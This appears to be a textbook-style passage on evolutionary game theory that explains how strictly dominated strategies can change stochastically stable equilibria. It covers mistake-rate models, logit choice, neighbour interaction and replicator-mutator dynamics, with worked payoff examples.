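Kim and Wong (2010) proved in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies* that this effect is very general. An equilibrium is strict if anyone who deviates from it alone would earn less. For any strict equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy, adding a single suitable strategy, strictly dominated by all the original ones, makes that equilibrium the only stochastically stable one. If everyone adjusts at once, adding suitable dominated strategies can also make the population divide its time between strict equilibria in any proportions that can be written as whole-number fractions, such as two thirds and one third.

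Weidenholzer (2010), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, sets out their example, in which *W* is a large number.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 0 | −*W* |
| **B** | 4 | 6 | −2*W* |
| **C** | −3*W* | −3*W* | −3*W* |

Without C, it again takes mistakes by 60 percent of the population to leave all-B and by 40 percent to leave all-A, so B is favoured. But C hurts B players more than A players. In a population of 100, a B player who faces 98 other B players and one C player does better by switching to A if *W* is above 588. One mistake is then enough to move the population from all-B to all-A.

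With *W* at 588, a person who plays C by mistake earns −1,764, while B would have earned 6. The result depends on people being as likely to make this mistake as any other.

### The objection to counting

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, had already questioned the assumption that mistake rates are equal. They proved that if these rates can differ between population states, a suitable choice of small rates can produce any long-run prediction that is possible without mistakes.

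In the game with only A and B, for example, suppose people make mistakes with probability ε when B is the best reply and ε^α when A is. Leaving all-A still takes fewer mistakes than leaving all-B, but each one is rarer if α is greater than 1. A is favoured once 0.4α exceeds 0.6, so α must be above 1.5. If ε is 1 percent, mistakes around all-A must be rarer than about 1 in 1,000. The ratio between the two mistake rates also has to grow as mistakes become rarer. If people were always ten times less likely to make mistakes around all-A, B would still be favoured as ε approaches zero.

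Bergin and Lipman point out that mistake rates might well differ. If mistakes represent experiments, people have less reason to experiment when they already earn the highest payoff in the game. If they represent errors in calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations. Bergin and Lipman conclude that a prediction based on rare mistakes needs a model of why people make them, but they do not argue for any particular pattern of mistake rates.

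One such model supports the original prediction for games with two strategies. Weibull and van Damme (1999), in *Evolution and Refinement with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, assume that people can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, and that they take more care when they would lose more from a mistake. In a game like the one with A and B, the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave is also the one where people lose more from a mistake. Someone who plays A at all-B loses 3, while someone who plays B at all-A loses only 2. The model therefore favours B both because leaving all-B takes more mistakes and because those mistakes are less likely.

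A third strategy can make the number of mistakes a poor guide to how much payoff they lose. Myatt and Wallace (2000), in *Dominated Strategies and Equilibrium Selection*, also doubt that intelligent people often choose a dominated strategy by mistake. Misjudging what others are doing would never lead someone to choose it, and anyone who compared the payoffs would notice that another strategy is always better. They replace mistakes with differences in taste. The payoff table gives average payoffs, and a few people like a strategy enough to choose it even though it is dominated for the average person. The larger its disadvantage, the fewer such people there are.

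### When costlier mistakes are rarer

Under the logit rule from the section on rock-paper-scissors, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. When the noise level η is small, a mistake that loses Δ has a probability of about exp(−Δ/η). If people revise one at a time, the probability of a series of mistakes is the product of these terms, so it depends on the sum of the losses. For each equilibrium, there is a smallest total loss that takes the population out of it. As η tends to zero, the population spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium for which this smallest loss is larger.

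Dividing this total by the size of the population gives the loss per member. In the game with A and B, the first person to leave all-B loses 3. The loss falls steadily to zero by the time 60 percent have left, so it averages 1.5 among those who leave, and the loss per member of the population is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. For leaving all-A, it is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Leaving all-B involves the larger loss, so B is favoured, as before.

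With C in the game, people can leave all-B by switching to C. The first to switch loses 3 + *m*, and the loss falls to *m* when 3/23 of the population plays C. The losses over this path add up to (3/23)(1.5 + *m*), which is less than 0.4 if *m* is below about 1.57.

Another route is slightly cheaper. Once a share *c* of the population plays C, B's lead over A has shrunk from 3 to 3 − 23*c*. Further mistakes toward A then cost less than mistakes toward C, because they avoid the extra loss of *m*. Using C first and then A costs

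$$(3+m)c-11.5c^2+\frac{(3-23c)^2}{10}$$

For *m* up to 10.8, this is smallest at *c* = (10.8 − *m*)/82.8, where it equals

$$0.9-\frac{(10.8-m)^2}{165.6}$$

Leaving all-B is easier than leaving all-A when this is below 0.4, which requires *m* to be less than 10.8 − √82.8, or about 1.70.

| Margin *m* | Cost of leaving all-B | Cost of leaving all-A | Favoured equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | all-A |
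| 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 | all-A |
| 1.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | about even |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.40 | all-B |
| 10.8 or more | 0.90 | 0.40 | all-B |

C can therefore still change the prediction when people avoid costly mistakes, but only if it is not too much worse than A.

Kim and Wong's example fails this test. In the population of 100, the single mistake toward C carries a payoff loss of 1,770. The 60 mistakes toward A that it replaces carry a total loss of only about 180, so that longer route is far more likely, and B stays favoured. A smaller *W* does not help, because more people then have to choose C.

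### A near copy of the favoured strategy

Myatt and Wallace's example works the other way round. It includes a strategy X′, a copy of X that always earns 0.5 less. Adding X′ has no effect if all mistakes are equally likely, but it changes the prediction if mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer.

| | against X | against Y | against X′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Y** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
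| **X′** | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without X′, 60 percent of the population must switch by mistake to leave all-X, and 40 percent must do so to leave all-Y. Adding X′ changes neither number, so X is favoured with or without it if all mistakes are equally likely. But at all-X, a person loses 3 by switching to Y and only 0.5 by switching to X′. Both switches lower X's payoff equally, because X earns nothing against either strategy. The population can therefore leave all-X through many mistakes that each lose a person only 0.5.

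Under the logit rule, the resistance to leaving all-X falls from 0.9 to about 0.28, while the resistance to leaving all-Y remains 0.4, so Y is now favoured. If X′ earns *m* less than X, the resistance to leaving all-X is 0.6*m* − 0.1*m*², so X′ changes the prediction when *m* is below about 0.76.

In Myatt and Wallace's own model, with normally distributed tastes, their rough estimate of the limit is 0.94. Dokumacı and Sandholm (2011), in *Large Deviations and Multinomial Probit Choice*, later found an error in that model's formula for how rare unusual choices are. The formula is still correct when only one strategy earns more than the one chosen. If the margin is small, X′ meets this condition for nearly the whole way out of all-X, so the error does not overturn the conclusion in that case.

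Myatt and Wallace accept Bergin and Lipman's point that a model allowing any pattern of mistakes can never give a definite answer. They reply that differences in taste are a reasonable source of unusual choices, and that the pattern of choices then follows from the payoffs instead of from an arbitrary assumption. This is a good reply for people, whose tastes do differ, but the prediction still depends on the model. A normal distribution makes large deviations much rarer than the logit rule does, and only evidence about how often people make choices that lower their payoffs could show which is closer to the truth.

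### Interaction with neighbours

These predictions also come true only given enough time. In the game with A, B and C, a population of 11 leaves all-B after about 750 rounds on average. A population of 100 with the same mistake rate would take hundreds of trillions of rounds, because about 14 people would have to choose C at the same time.

Changes can happen much faster if people play only with their neighbours. Suppose people stand in a circle and each plays with the person on either side. B is a best reply for anyone with at least one neighbour who plays B and none who plays C. If one person switches to B when everyone plays A, the neighbours may follow, then their neighbours, until B has spread around the circle. If one person switches to C when everyone plays B, the two neighbours may switch to A, but the A players at the edge of this group soon switch back to B.

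Suppose people are arranged in a circle and each plays with the *k* nearest people on each side. Suppose also that, before we add any dominated strategies, one strategy is the only best reply whenever at least half of a person's opponents play it. Weidenholzer proved that this strategy remains the only stochastically stable outcome, whatever dominated strategies we add, if the population is larger than (*k* + 1)(3*k* + 1). This threshold is 8 for *k* = 1 and 96 for *k* = 5. In smaller circles, added dominated strategies may still change the result. Opolot (2016), in *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks*, gives conditions under which the prediction for a network depends neither on added dominated strategies nor on the model of mistakes.

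However, playing only with neighbours does not always remove the effect if people keep making mistakes at a steady rate. Miękisz gives an example on a square grid, where each person plays with four neighbours and follows the logit rule. X and Y are the two equilibrium strategies, and both strictly dominate a third strategy, D. X earns 2 + α against itself, where α is slightly above zero, and Y earns 2 against itself. X and Y each earn 1.1 against the other. D earns 0.1 against X but 1 against Y.

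X is favoured without D, but adding D leads nearly everyone on a large enough grid to play Y if α is small and the noise is low but not too low. When nearly everyone plays Y, a person loses only 0.9 per neighbour by choosing X and 1 by choosing D, so both mistakes are fairly common. When nearly everyone plays X, a person loses 1.9 or more per neighbour by choosing D, so that mistake is much rarer. The population therefore has a larger number of fairly likely states close to all-Y than close to all-X, and on a large grid this can outweigh X's slightly higher payoff.

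A rough calculation shows that, at a noise level of 0.5, the effect occurs only if α is less than about 0.0001. If the noise falls far enough, X becomes favoured again, so X is stochastically stable with or without D. Miękisz's example shows that D can affect a large population with a fixed mistake rate even when it has no effect in the limit of vanishing mistakes.

### The replicator equation with rare mutation

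A dominated strategy can also affect the long-run result in an infinite population, where mutation is a steady flow without random bursts of mistakes. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011) study the replicator equation with mutation in *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, using the following game.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 1 | 1 | α |
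| **Strategy 2** | 1 | 1 | β |
| **Strategy 3** | α | β | γ |

Here α and β are less than 1, and γ is low enough for at least one of the other strategies to dominate strategy 3. If we delete strategy 3, the other two always earn the same payoff, so their shares stay at their starting values under the replicator equation. Adding mutation that produces both equally often would bring each share to one half.

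Now suppose that a small fraction μ of offspring are mutants, equally likely to use any of the three strategies. Selection keeps strategy 3 rare, but mutation keeps producing it. If α is greater than β, strategy 1 earns slightly more than strategy 2 because it does better against these few mutants. This advantage is proportional to μ, but so is the pull of mutation towards equal shares. As in the ultimatum game, rarer mutation therefore does not change the balance. In the limit, the share *x* of strategy 1 satisfies

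$$\frac{\alpha-\beta}{1-\alpha x-\beta(1-x)}=\frac{1}{1-x}-\frac1x$$

The left side is the advantage from meeting strategy 3, and the right side is the effect of mutation, both divided by the same multiple of μ. With α = 0.99 and β = 0.01, strategy 1 ends up with about 91 percent of the population. Swapping α and β reduces its share to 9 percent. If μ is 0.0001, strategy 3 has only about 0.03 percent of the population in either case.

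The size of the effect again depends on how inferior the dominated strategy is. With α = 0.99, strategy 3 earns only 0.01 less than strategy 1 when it meets strategy 1, so selection removes it slowly and more of it accumulates. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, strategy 1 ends up with only 59 percent.

The example also depends on strategies 1 and 2 earning the same payoff when strategy 3 is absent. In the game with A, B and C, all-A and all-B are both strict equilibria, and a tiny flow of mutants hardly moves the population from either. When strategies tie, the shares at which the population settles can matter later. Izquierdo and Izquierdo imagine a fourth species that does well against strategy 2 and against itself but badly against strategy 1. It might invade when strategy 2 has 91 percent of the population but fail when strategy 2 has 9 percent. Strategy 3 could therefore determine whether the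 fourth species invades, even though an observer might never see strategy 3.
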